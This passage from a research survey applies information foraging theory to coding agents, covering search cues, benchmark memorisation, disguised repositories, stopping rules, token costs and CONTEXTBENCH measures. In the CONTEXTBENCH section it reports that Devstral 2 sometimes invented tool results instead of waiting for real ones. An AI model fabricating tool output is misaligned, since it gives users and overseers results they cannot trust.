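Shared wording was the main link between the task and the needed file in only 96 of the 287 tasks. In 101, the main link was causal, meaning the failure appeared in one place and its cause was in another. The rest depended mostly on convention, such as where a project keeps its tests, or on the structure of the code. These categories are rough, since most tasks had more than one kind of link. It is also unclear from the overall miss rates whether agents mainly missed files that shared little wording with the task.

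Codex with GPT-5.4 missed many files that a search by meaning could find. Qin and Xie had a separate model, Qwen3-8B, rank every file by its similarity in meaning to the task. In 16.7 percent of all tasks, the top 20 files included a needed one, while Codex touched none of the needed files. These tasks account for about three fifths of Codex's misses. The comparison favors the ranking because it counts 20 files per task, while Codex looked at about six. In another 10.1 percent of tasks, Codex reached a needed file that the ranking missed.

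The labels come from what developers changed, so an agent that missed a labelled file might have found a useful unlabelled one. The agents in this study also only gathered files and never attempted a fix, so a miss does not necessarily mean that a repair would have failed.

### When familiar names disappear

Chen and colleagues tested the third prediction most directly in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked tasks from public Python projects, while keeping the bugs and the behaviour of the code the same. The disguise had four layers:

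- A language model reworded the bug report, and a second model checked that nothing essential had gone missing.
- A translator gave the project's folders, files, classes and functions new names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It converted the agent's commands back to the real names before running them.
- A program changed the order of functions and classes within files.
- An agent rewrote the code near the fault in a different form that behaved the same way.

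The last two layers applied only to files or code involved in the correct fix. Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked. They then ran each model in mini-SWE-agent, with and without the full disguise:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% → 36.2% | 20.5 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% → 35.6% | 11.3 → 19.8 |
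| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% → 66.8% | 46.2 → 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% → 42.3% | 51.0 → 92.4 |

The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini's drop was the largest, but its test was harsher than the others because it included only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of having appeared in models' training data.

Moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small probes of the code made up 81.6 percent of the additional actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6 percent for DeepSeek. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek often ran code to see what it did. DeepSeek used far more actions and its success rate fell less, so longer exploration may make up for some of the missing cues.

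In one case, the agent searched more widely in the disguised repository, which an action count alone can't show. The bug in that case, django-11999, is that Django overwrites a user-defined method named on the pattern `get_FOO_display`. In the original repository, the agent searched for that pattern in the models folder and soon found the faulty code. In the disguised version, it listed the Python files, inspected the top-level folders, and searched both source code and tests. It kept checking even after it found the right code. It made the same fix in both versions, but took 217 actions in the disguised one and 37 in the original.

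Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested this way by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points and didn't lower the other two. A theory based purely on shared words has trouble explaining this, because the translator also converted the project's own names in the bug report, so they still matched the names in the code. The new names may be less informative, since "LedgerSuite" doesn't describe what the class does as "QuerySet" did. The old names may also have helped the models retrieve memorized information about the project.

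To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27 percent of them with or without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder. That is only 19 tasks, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. The change in effort is stronger evidence. With the disguise, the model took 8 percent more actions on the new tasks, compared with 76 percent more on the old ones. If uninformative names were the main problem, the two increases should have been closer.

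Weakening a single cue can have much less effect. When Tamoyan and colleagues removed file paths from the bug reports but left the repository and its names unchanged, the share of faulty files that their search tool ranked first fell only from 81.3 to 80.0 percent. The reports still contained error messages and function names that the tool could use.

Qin and Xie varied the starting cues in a small trial with 45 tasks. Codex, running GPT-5.5, began with either no files or a few irrelevant ones. With no files, it made 3.7 tool calls on average and reached a needed file in 51 percent of tasks. With irrelevant files, it made 8.5 calls and reached a needed file in 73 percent. The third prediction fits the second result but not the first, because an agent that starts with no files also has weak cues, yet it searched little. Each condition had only one run per task, so the trial should be repeated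 before anyone relies on the difference.

### Training as a second source of scent

An agent can estimate where the fault lies from what it reads during the task and from what the model learned in training. Much of what models learn is general, like an experienced developer's knowledge that web frameworks tend to have a folder for database code. An experienced developer who is new to a project has this kind of knowledge but no memory of the project itself.

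The same cue can justify opening a file for one agent and not for another, depending on how likely each thought the file was to contain the fault. Suppose a project has 200 files and a developer new to it thinks each is equally likely to contain the fault. The odds on any one file are 1 to 199. If the developer then sees a cue that is ten times likelier to appear when the fault is in that file than when it isn't, the odds rise to 10 to 199, or about 5 percent. A model with information about similar past bugs in the project might start with odds of 1 to 3 for the same file. The same cue raises those odds to 10 to 3, or about 77 percent, which gives the model good reason to open the file at once, while the developer still lacks one.

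This starting estimate can be strong even when the model can't see the code. Tamoyan and colleagues took away a model's tools and its view of the repository, and masked every file path in the bug report. Qwen3-235B's first guess still recovered 57.9 percent of the faulty files on SWE-bench Verified. It recovered more than 85 percent on the popular libraries requests and scikit-learn, but 33.3 percent on pylint and seaborn, which are less common. In a check of 50 successful cases, the model relied on well-known functions and on error messages that identify a single module.

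The gap was similar in Naagarajan's recall test. Among reports that didn't name the faulty file, the largest Gemma model named a correct one within five guesses for 38.7 percent of those from four widely studied projects, but only 11.1 percent of those from 84 others. In the recall test by Chen and colleagues, every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18 percent.

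In the last group of tasks, an agent may have the answer in memory before it starts searching. More often its memory is incomplete and works like scent, making some paths more promising without showing which is right. Memory can also replace searching. When Tamoyan and colleagues ran their tool with DeepSeek-R1, the model named a location without making any tool calls in 10 percent of tasks. It recovered 69.3 percent of the faulty files in those cases, compared with 73.6 percent when it used the tools.

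### A direct test

All this evidence is indirect. It shows that changing the cues changes how well agents do and how long they search, but it doesn't show that scent predicts which file an agent opens next. Lawrance and colleagues used PFIS to test that link for developers, but no published study appears to have fitted PFIS, or a similar model, to the trajectories of coding agents.

In the closest work, Naagarajan measured how models rate single pieces of code, not where agents go, and *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) uses Pirolli's scent rule to design a web agent. That agent decides whether to open a browser or run a search by adding up preset weights for features of the user's instructions. Because it was built to follow scent, it can't show whether ordinary agents do.

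The test would be fairly simple. At each step, a researcher would list the unopened files mentioned in the text the agent has received so far. A formula like the one in PFIS would score each file by comparing the words around its mentions with the bug report. The researcher would then check where the file the agent opens next ranks by score. Random choices would rank in the middle on average.

In the shop's code, `discounts.py` should rank near the top after the first search. The test should count the agent's later search for `clean_code` as following a link, because agents without a clickable editor get from a call to its definition by searching for the name.

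Two other explanations would need ruling out. Agents may just open the first search hit, and every hit contains words that the agent chose. They may also be going by memory. The researcher could measure memory by asking the same model to rank the files from the project's name and the bug report, with a list of paths but no code. A standard choice model can then weigh the explanations against each other:

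$$P(\text{open } f) = \frac{e^{\,a\,s_f + b\,m_f + c\,p_f}}{\sum_g e^{\,a\,s_g + b\,m_g + c\,p_g}}$$

Here $s_f$ is the scent of file $f$, $m_f$ is its score from memory, and $p_f$ reflects its position in the latest search results. The sum runs over all the files the agent could open. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, estimated from many trajectories, measure how much each factor adds after accounting for the other two. If $a$ were near zero, word-based scent would add almost nothing to memory and search position, and the simplest form of the first prediction would fail.

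Running the test on both original and disguised repositories would make it more informative, because $b$ should shrink when the names are unfamiliar. Changing one cue at a time would be even better. For example, a researcher could rename one file, restart the agent from the same point many times, and count how often it still opens that file.

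## When should a searcher stop reading, and when do agents stop?

Scent helps a searcher choose which file to open. The searcher must then decide how much of it to read before trying another, and when to stop reading and make the fix. Information foraging theory borrows a rule from biology for deciding when to leave a file.

### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov modelled a predator whose food comes in patches, with nothing to eat in between. The predator gains food quickly at first, then more slowly as it uses up the patch. It spends too much time travelling if it leaves early, and too much time finding the remaining food if it leaves late. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, it should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the best average rate it can get across the whole habitat.

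For a searcher in a repository, the patches are files and the travel is the search for the next file. If all files are alike, the rate of gain is

$$R(n) = \frac{G(n)}{s + n}$$

Here $s$ is the number of tool calls it takes to find a file, $n$ is the number of calls spent reading it, and $G(n)$ is the total number of useful lines those reads yield. Suppose successive reads of a file yield 5, 3 and 1 useful lines:

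| Reads before leaving | Total useful lines | Lines per call if finding a file costs 2 calls | Lines per call if it costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.67 | **3.33** |
| 2 | 8 | **2.00** | 3.20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.80 | 2.57 |

When finding a file takes two calls, the searcher should leave after two reads. A third read would add only one useful line, fewer than the average of two per call that the searcher gets by moving on. If one search finds two files, each file takes only half a call to find, and the searcher should leave after a single read. The theory therefore predicts that when files take few calls to find, searchers will read many files and only a little of each.

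The general result takes one step of calculus. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out Charnov's full version, which allows for several kinds of patch and subtracts the energy spent on searching. With one kind of patch and reading time $T$, setting the derivative of $G(T)/(s+T)$ to zero gives

$$G'(T^*) = \frac{G(T^*)}{s + T^*}$$

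The left side is the current yield and the right side is the overall average. The same threshold applies to every kind of patch, so a searcher should leave a poor file sooner than a rich one.

Animals roughly follow the theorem. In a 1977 experiment by R. A. Cowie, great tits stayed longer in each patch when the patches were further apart. Guinea pigs and screaming hairy armadillos also changed their behaviour in the predicted direction, but they took more from each patch than the theorem's optimum.

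A forager can also get by on a simple habit. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (2026), a modelling study, compares the ideal with habits such as leaving after a fixed time without a find or after a fixed number of finds. A searcher who always reads twice would look rational when finding a file takes two calls. The habit would show only if the number of calls needed to find a file changed.

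### What a read costs an agent

Counting calls understates what an agent pays, because the model receives the whole context again at every step. An agent pays for the call, for the text that comes back, and for carrying that text through every later step. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, calculate the cost of a whole run as

$$\text{cost} = U + cC + pO$$

$U$ is the number of fresh input tokens, $C$ the number of cached input tokens and $O$ the number of output tokens. Cached tokens are those at the start of a prompt that the provider has already processed for an earlier step, so it charges less for them. The prices $c$ and $p$ are relative to the price of fresh input. In the price lists that Yang and colleagues cite, cached input costs 2.5 to 10 percent as much as fresh input, and output costs five to six times as much as fresh input.

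The same prices give the cost of a single read. Suppose the context holds 30,000 tokens, the model writes 100 tokens to request a file of 2,000 tokens, and the run continues for 40 steps after the one in which the model first receives the file. With $c = 0.1$ and $p = 5$, the costs in units of one fresh token are:

- 3,500 for the call (3,000 to process the existing context again and 500 for the request)
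- 2,000 for the text of the file
- 8,000 for carrying the file through the remaining 40 steps

Carrying the file uses more units than requesting and receiving it. A text search that returned 200 tokens of hits at the same point would use 4,500 units in total, a third as many as the read. This matters because, in the theorem, the best time to leave depends on the ratio of search effort to reading effort. In the earlier example, the searcher should leave after one read if each read takes four times the effort, just as if search took a quarter of the effort. By this reasoning, an agent should read short extracts from many files.

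In practice, reading does account for most of the tokens an agent uses. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) found that read operations made up 76.1 percent of the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 used in mini-SWE-agent. Caching makes it cheaper to keep earlier text in the context, but the model still has to process the same number of tokens, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out.

An agent can't cheaply undo a bad read either. Deleting a file from the context changes the prompt from that point on, so the provider has to process everything after it afresh. If an agent removes $B$ tokens that have $S$ tokens after them, with $R$ steps left, Yang and colleagues show that the removal pays only if

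$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S$$

If 1,000 tokens are deleted from in front of 5,000 others and $c = 0.1$, the run would need more than 45 further steps to recover the cost. Deletion can also make the agent reread files. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

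Yang and colleagues also tried giving agents up to about 14,000 tokens of relevant code at the start. The Qwen models they tested then made 18 to 34 percent fewer reads and searches, while random code of the same length made no difference. But even with cached input at a tenth of the normal price, the runs cost 33 to 42 percent more, because carrying the extra code cost more than the searches it replaced. The share of tasks solved didn't measurably change.

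An agent that weighed its gains against the tokens it used would need some idea of how many tokens a task would take. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked models to predict this number. The correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best, and the models consistently guessed too low. Training that penalised long runs could still make an agent use fewer tokens without teaching it to predict how many it would use.

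### Stopping when the facts suffice

The main objection to applying the theorem here is that it assumes many patches and gains that add up. Ten apples are worth twice as much as five, but a diagnosis needs only one sufficient set of facts. In the shop, the agent needs to know that the table holds upper-case discount codes and that `clean_code` does not change lower-case letters. Once it knows both, more reading adds nothing to the diagnosis, however many relevant lines it finds. A searcher who only maximised useful lines per call would keep opening files and never make the fix.

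Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, make this distinction for a related problem, choosing how many tools to give an agent before it starts a task. If each tool contributes its own separate value, the best choice is to include every tool whose value per unit of cost is high enough. If the task needs a complete set, the payoff is

$$U(A) = \mathbf{1}\{G \subseteq A\} - \lambda \sum_{j \in A} c_j$$

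$A$ is the set of items the agent gets, and $G$ is the set it needs. The first term is 1 if $A$ contains everything in $G$ and 0 otherwise, $c_j$ is the cost of item $j$, and $\lambda$ converts costs into units of task value. Under this payoff, one more item is worth only the probability that it completes the set.

A searcher who looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. Suppose the fix is worth 1, each read subtracts 0.1, and there is an 80 percent chance that two particular files together contain everything the agent needs, though neither is enough alone. The first read can't complete the set, so judged on its own it loses 0.1. The two reads together have an expected value of 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6. For this reason, Feng and colleagues compare stopping now with the best later stopping point.

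The same idea gives a general rule for investigation: stop when the expected value of another look, or series of looks, falls below its cost. In symbols, looking further is worthwhile if

$$E_o\!\left[\max_a V(a \mid o)\right] - \max_a V(a) > \text{cost}$$

where $a$ is a possible fix, $V$ is its expected value and $o$ is what the look might reveal. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the fault is in `clean_code` and a 30 percent chance that it is in the table of codes. A correct fix is worth 1, so acting now is worth 0.7. A test that would settle the question raises that to 1, so the agent should run it if it costs less than 0.3. A look that would leave the agent with the same choice whatever it revealed is worth nothing under this rule, which is also why performative search is a waste.

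Language models can follow such a rule when given explicit numbers. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a version of Pandora's box, a search problem that Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the model is given each box's probability. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount $\gamma$. The best policy is to commit to a box once its probability exceeds $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the most likely one. If the probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 percent, the model should check first when $\gamma$ is 0.9 but commit at once when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

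The model followed the best policy in 94 percent of problems with reasoning on and 20 percent with reasoning off. It also did badly when it had no probabilities, but nobody could work out the best policy without them.

Ding and colleagues then tried a task closer to real coding. The agent had to write code to load a data file whose format it could only guess from the file name. It could check details of the format first or simply run the code. The researchers varied the relative penalties for the two, yet the agent always checked first, even after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for keeping penalties low. It adapted to the penalties only when a separate small model supplied probabilities for each format. Always checking lost the agent little reward, though, since adding the probabilities to the training raised the average reward only from 0.259 to 0.268.

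### Agents that keep querying a useless source

If a source keeps returning nothing useful, it eventually isn't worth querying again. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents stop at that point. They mainly tested agents on question answering rather than code, which let them control exactly when the source failed.

The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. The agent had ten paragraphs to search and could take up to eight actions, including answering. To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced a result with a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs the source always failed or never did. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. An agent that always gave up early, or never gave up, therefore couldn't do well in all of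 these conditions.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the run. The seven agents ran on four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to search.

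Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 percent of questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped more readily, but it still ran out of actions on 29 of 65 comparable questions.

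Stopping would often have helped, because the models could sometimes answer from memory. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Left alone, it answered only one of those 114. Overconfidence in further searching does not fully explain why the agents continued. In another discarded copy, the researchers asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances if they continued and if they answered now. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

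#### Separating evidence from the clock

An agent that stops after five useless results may be responding to the results, or it may just stop at the sixth step. When a source fails from the start, the run of useless results and the number of steps grow together. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step, a measure they call the time-matched contrast:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

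Suppose an agent has seen four results. In one set of runs it judged all four useless, and in another it judged only the second useful. If it answers at that point in 30 percent of the first set and 10 percent of the second, $\Delta$ is +0.20. An agent that decides when to answer only by counting steps would score about zero, because both sets are at the same step.

All four open models scored below zero without intervention, from −0.02 to −0.11. A negative score could be partly reasonable, since an agent with one useful result has more reason to answer. The researchers checked this with a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from that of the current run of useless ones. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result had essentially no effect, changing the chance of answering by −0.02 to −0.01.

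#### What changes when agents know more

The original instructions didn't mention the action limit or permit answers from memory, so continuing to search might have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues added the permission and the limit in stages. Permission to use memory barely changed the behavior of two of the smaller models, and it made Qwen3-8B stop early whether or not the source was about to recover. When the instructions stated the action limit, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action.

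When the budget doubled from eight actions to 16, these models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, which shows how much they depended on the deadline. They made roughly twice as many tool calls on a failing source and answered no more questions correctly. Qwen3-32B's answers shifted by only one step, but its $\Delta$ with a stated budget was 0.00, so it was also stopping mostly by time.

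Three other additions helped only a little: writing the stopping rule into the instructions, charging for each call, and showing agents a running count of useless results. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the written rule. Another experiment was closer to foraging because it gave agents a second search tool that worked. When the first tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched after one useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17 percent of questions by the fourth action. None of the four models became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated.

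#### The enforced rule

Finally, the researchers took the decision away from the agents. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, the scaffold removed every option except answering. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six patterns of failure:

| Agent | Left alone | Budget stated | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
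| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | not tested | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | not tested | 65.3% |
| Search-R1 | 40.3% | not tested | 42.7% |

The enforced rule helped every agent, although Sonnet 5's gain could be chance because it ran on only 100 questions. Telling agents their budget worked about as well for several models and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, so a good success rate doesn't show that an agent stops for good reasons. The two methods differed in how many calls were wasted. Under the enforced rule, the typical stopping point stayed the same when the budget doubled.

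A threshold of five failures was suitable partly because sources that recovered did so after at most three. In a separate test where the source recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success by 21 percentage points. A good stopping rule depends on how often persistence succeeds, which an agent in an unfamiliar repository can't know in advance.

The results held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, but they don't transfer directly to code, where continuing to search is easier to justify. A text search that finds nothing in a repository is often informative because it shows that a word isn't there. A coding agent that stops searching may also have to edit code without having found the fault, whereas a question-answering agent can fall back on memory.

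### Exploring a repository just enough

*JET* provides evidence from real repositories, though its agents answer questions about code rather than change it. After every step, the researchers made the agent answer with what it had found so far, and a language model graded the answer. They call the earliest step with the highest grade the golden step, and they call any steps after it over-exploration. On average, the grades levelled off while many agents were still exploring. In one case, an answer forced after the third tool call scored higher than the answer the agent gave 26 calls later.

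An agent can't identify the golden step while it is searching, because it doesn't know how its current answer would score. A further check can also be sensible even if it finds nothing new. The useful test is whether an agent can learn to recognise a good stopping point without seeing the scores.

To teach this, the researchers cut off each training example at the golden step, added a short explanation of why the agent had enough information to answer, and gave that explanation extra weight in training. After Qwen3-8B trained on its own shortened runs, its tool calls per question fell from 18.1 to 12.2, while its score barely changed (30.88 to 30.84 out of 50). Ministral-3-8B went from 14.7 calls to 12.9 and lost about one point.

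Cutting every run at the halfway point worked much worse. Ministral then made only 6.8 calls, but its score fell from 35.8 to 29.7. Questions differ in how much exploration they need, so a fixed quota is a poor substitute for judging whether there is enough evidence.

Some over-exploration comes from training on a stronger model's work. The researchers also trained both models on 1,000 complete runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-8B's answers improved considerably, but its average number of tool calls rose to 22.7. On a question about how the Python tool tox finds the right interpreter, this version had read the relevant code within 11 calls, but it made 18 more, going through helper scripts and tests until it reached the step limit. A version trained on shortened runs stopped after 11 calls and scored 41 instead of 32.

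On the larger of the two sets of questions, however, shortening Sonnet's runs cut Qwen3-8B's calls by 28 percent but also lowered its score from 52.8 to 47.5 out of 100. Some of the later exploration was evidently useful.

As in the question-answering experiment, telling the agent its budget did not replace judging the evidence. With a stated budget of 29 calls and advice on how to use it, Qwen3-8B made 44 percent more calls than before, and Ministral's count barely changed. *JET* tested only these two small models, so larger ones may respond differently.

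### Rate, habit or deadline

Agents simpler than language models also overstay. Fonseca and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to collect rewards from two patches in a simulated field. The reward shrank by about 1 percent with each step in a patch, and the distance between the patches varied from 3 to 9 steps. By the theorem, the best stay is about 24 steps at the shortest distance and about 40 at the longest.

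One agent, which learned by trial and error alone, stayed far too long. On average, it stayed longest at the shortest distance, where it should have left soonest. Another agent learned to predict how the field would change and left close to when the theorem says it should, usually slightly late. The researchers attribute the better result to prediction, but the two agents also used different learning methods, and neither was tuned. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding an agent for what it collects doesn't guarantee that it learns when to leave.

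More specific training can help language models learn when to stop searching. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) scored each search by how new and how helpful its results were. During training, a controller sent the model a message to stop after several low-scoring searches, or to search once more if it tried to stop while searches were still useful and its answer was doubtful. The researchers gradually withdrew these messages, so the finished model worked without them. When trained without these messages, the smaller of their two models answered 38.0 percent of questions correctly, compared with 41.1 percent when trained with them. *CaRT* (2025) also trains models to stop gathering information once they have enough, for example in medical diagnosis.

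Coding agents also show signs of overstaying, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified and compared the 100 tasks that none of them solved with the 230 that all of them did. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks, with an increase of under half a million for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models can't detect when they are unable to solve a task. But a rational searcher would also spend longer on a hard task while the next look still had a fair chance of helping.

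Repeated reading is more likely to be wasteful, since an unchanged file provides little new information. In the models that used the most tokens, around half of all file views and edits repeated an action on the same file. Some of these repeats are justified, such as checking an edit or recovering text that has dropped out of the context.

The possible stopping rules make different predictions, so an experiment could tell them apart:

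| What changes | Maximises useful lines per call | Weighs the value of another look | Follows a fixed routine | Works to a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files gets cheaper | Reads less of each file | Checks more files before deciding | No change | No change |
| The decisive fact turns up early | Moves on to the next file | Makes the fix | Finishes the routine | Keeps reading |
| The step limit doubles | No change | Little change | No change | Searches about twice as long |

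The smaller models in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* worked to a deadline once they knew of one, and the agent in *Calibrate-Then-Act* followed a routine. The agents in *JET* often kept reading after they had enough, which fits any of the rules except weighing the value of another look. Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception, scoring +0.12 without help on a version of the time-matched contrast based on when the source actually failed. Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

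No published experiment appears to have tested the theorem's central prediction on coding agents. A researcher could test it by changing only the search tool, so that each call returns either one matching file or five. If agents maximise a rate, they should read less of each file when they get five. The researcher would need to compare files of similar relevance, because the fifth match is usually less relevant than the first and worth less reading anyway.

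## Why do agents gather code they never use?

An agent that keeps reading after it has enough will collect code it never uses. Even an agent that stops at the right moment will collect some, because it has to open some files to find out that they don't matter. To measure how much of the code an agent reads goes unused, researchers need a standard for what each task required. *CONTEXTBENCH*, the February 2026 benchmark that recorded agents going astray in Django, provides one for 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages.

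### How experts marked the needed code

The researchers took their tasks from four existing benchmarks and removed duplicates. They favoured tasks that few agents had solved, and tasks whose correct fix changed many files or distant parts of the project. These tasks are therefore harder than ordinary bug fixes and probably require more reading.

For each task, an experienced developer started from the correct fix and traced the code it depended on, such as the functions it called. The developer marked enough code to solve the task and as little else as possible. This took about 40 minutes per task on average. The researchers gave GPT-5 only the marked code and let it attempt the fix five times. If at least one attempt passed the project's tests, a second developer removed anything redundant and the two agreed on a final version. If all five failed, two more developers took turns marking the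 code from scratch, and the three agreed on a version.

The result is the gold context, which averages about 460 lines in four files. A successful attempt by GPT-5 shows that the marked code can be enough, but not that every line is necessary. For 82 tasks with two different working fixes, the researchers also traced a gold context from each fix, and the two contexts overlapped by 95 percent on average.

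The developers who marked the gold context already knew the answer. It includes the code needed to write the fix but leaves out the code someone would have to read to find where the fix belongs. In the online shop, a developer who started from the corrected `clean_code` might mark only that function and the table of upper-case codes. An agent has to find that code first, so it will read some code outside the gold context even if it searches perfectly.

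### Recall, precision and drop

Before an agent submits its fix, the scaffold makes it list the files and line ranges it used. Call the gold lines $G$, the lines the agent opened $S$, and the lines it declared $D$. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D|} \qquad \text{drop} = 1 - \frac{|D \cap G|}{|S \cap G|}$$

Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent declared. Precision is the share of the declared code that the task needed. Drop is the share of the needed code that the agent saw but left out of its declaration.

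Suppose an agent opens 300 lines, including 50 of the 60 gold lines, and then declares 100 lines, 40 of which are gold. Its recall is 40/60, or 0.67, its precision is 40/100, or 0.40, and its drop is 1 − 40/50, or 0.20. Yet 250 of the 300 lines it opened, or 83 percent, were not gold. If it had opened 3,000 lines, including the same 50 gold lines, and declared the same 100, all three scores would be the same. Drop is calculated only from gold lines, so a drop of 0.20 doesn't mean the agent used 80 percent of what it read.

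A fourth measure, redundancy, is the share of the code opened at each step that the agent had already opened, averaged over every step after the first. An agent that opens lines 1 to 100 and then lines 51 to 150 scores 0.50.

*CONTEXTBENCH* also has an efficiency score, meant to reward agents that find the needed code early. It takes the share of gold code the agent has seen so far at each step and averages it over all steps. But the score rises if the agent keeps reading after it has found everything. An agent that finds all the gold code at its fifth step, and none before, scores 0.20 if it stops there and 0.80 if it continues for another 15 steps.

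### What four models read and declared

The researchers ran four models in mini-SWE-agent on 500 of the tasks. Recall and precision in the table are for lines of code.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Redundancy | Drop | Lines per reading step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 119 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 30 | 53.0% |
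| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 26 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12 | 40.2% |

At a typical step, the models had already seen about half or more of the code they opened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated itself most and also solved the most tasks, so repetition alone is a poor sign of failure.

The two models with the highest drop also had the highest precision, which suggests that they declared less. Dividing recall by the share of gold context kept (1 minus drop) gives a rough estimate of how much of the gold context each model had seen. If drop also refers to lines, the estimate is 72 to 74 percent for GPT-5, Sonnet and Devstral, and 55 percent for Gemini. By this estimate, Devstral saw nearly as much of the gold context as the two leaders but declared much less of it. The researchers suggest that Gemini and Devstral solved fewer tasks because they dropped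 gold context. Four models are too few to establish this, and Devstral's figures need extra caution because it sometimes invented tool results instead of waiting for real ones.

"Used" code here means code the agent reported using when asked after it finished the fix. An agent can omit a file that influenced it or list one that didn't. Agents were also told to leave out tests, documentation and error messages, so an agent that learned from a test how a function should behave had no way to report that.

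These models are from 2025, and the public leaderboard for *CONTEXTBENCH* lists only these four. More recently, *TraceLite* (2026) examined repetition in runs of GPT-5.6-Luna in mini-SWE-agent and found that 41.75 percent of tool results overlapped with at least one other result in the same run. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a result can count as overlapping even if most of its text is new.

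### Five kinds of unused reading

Some unused reading is a necessary part of searching, some is a mistake, and some only looks unused because of how researchers measure it.

*Ruled-out candidates* are files that an agent opened because they might hold the prey, but that didn't. The shop's banner file would be one if the agent opened it. Under information foraging theory, some of this reading is unavoidable, because a searcher chooses a file based on an estimate of its value and learns the actual value only by opening it. Suppose three files have a 60, 30 and 10 percent chance of holding the fault. A perfect searcher opens them in that order and still reads an average of 0.5 unneeded files per task (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2). With ten equally likely files, the average is 4.5.

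Better cues would reduce that number, but short descriptions reveal little about what code does. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 45 questions about the behaviour of 15 Python classes. The model answered 27 correctly when given the source code, six when given the functions' signatures and built-in descriptions, and four when given a prose summary. A larger model's summaries were no more useful than a small model's. Some repositories also contain many files that look relevant but aren't. In the version of Ansible examined in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), the test folder held 3,270 files and the main code folder held 532.

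*Orientation* is reading to learn how a project is organised, like the mapping that Lawrance and colleagues saw in human developers. An agent does this when it lists folders or reads the project's introduction. According to the theory, some orientation is unavoidable in an unfamiliar project, though a model that learned about the project in training should need less.

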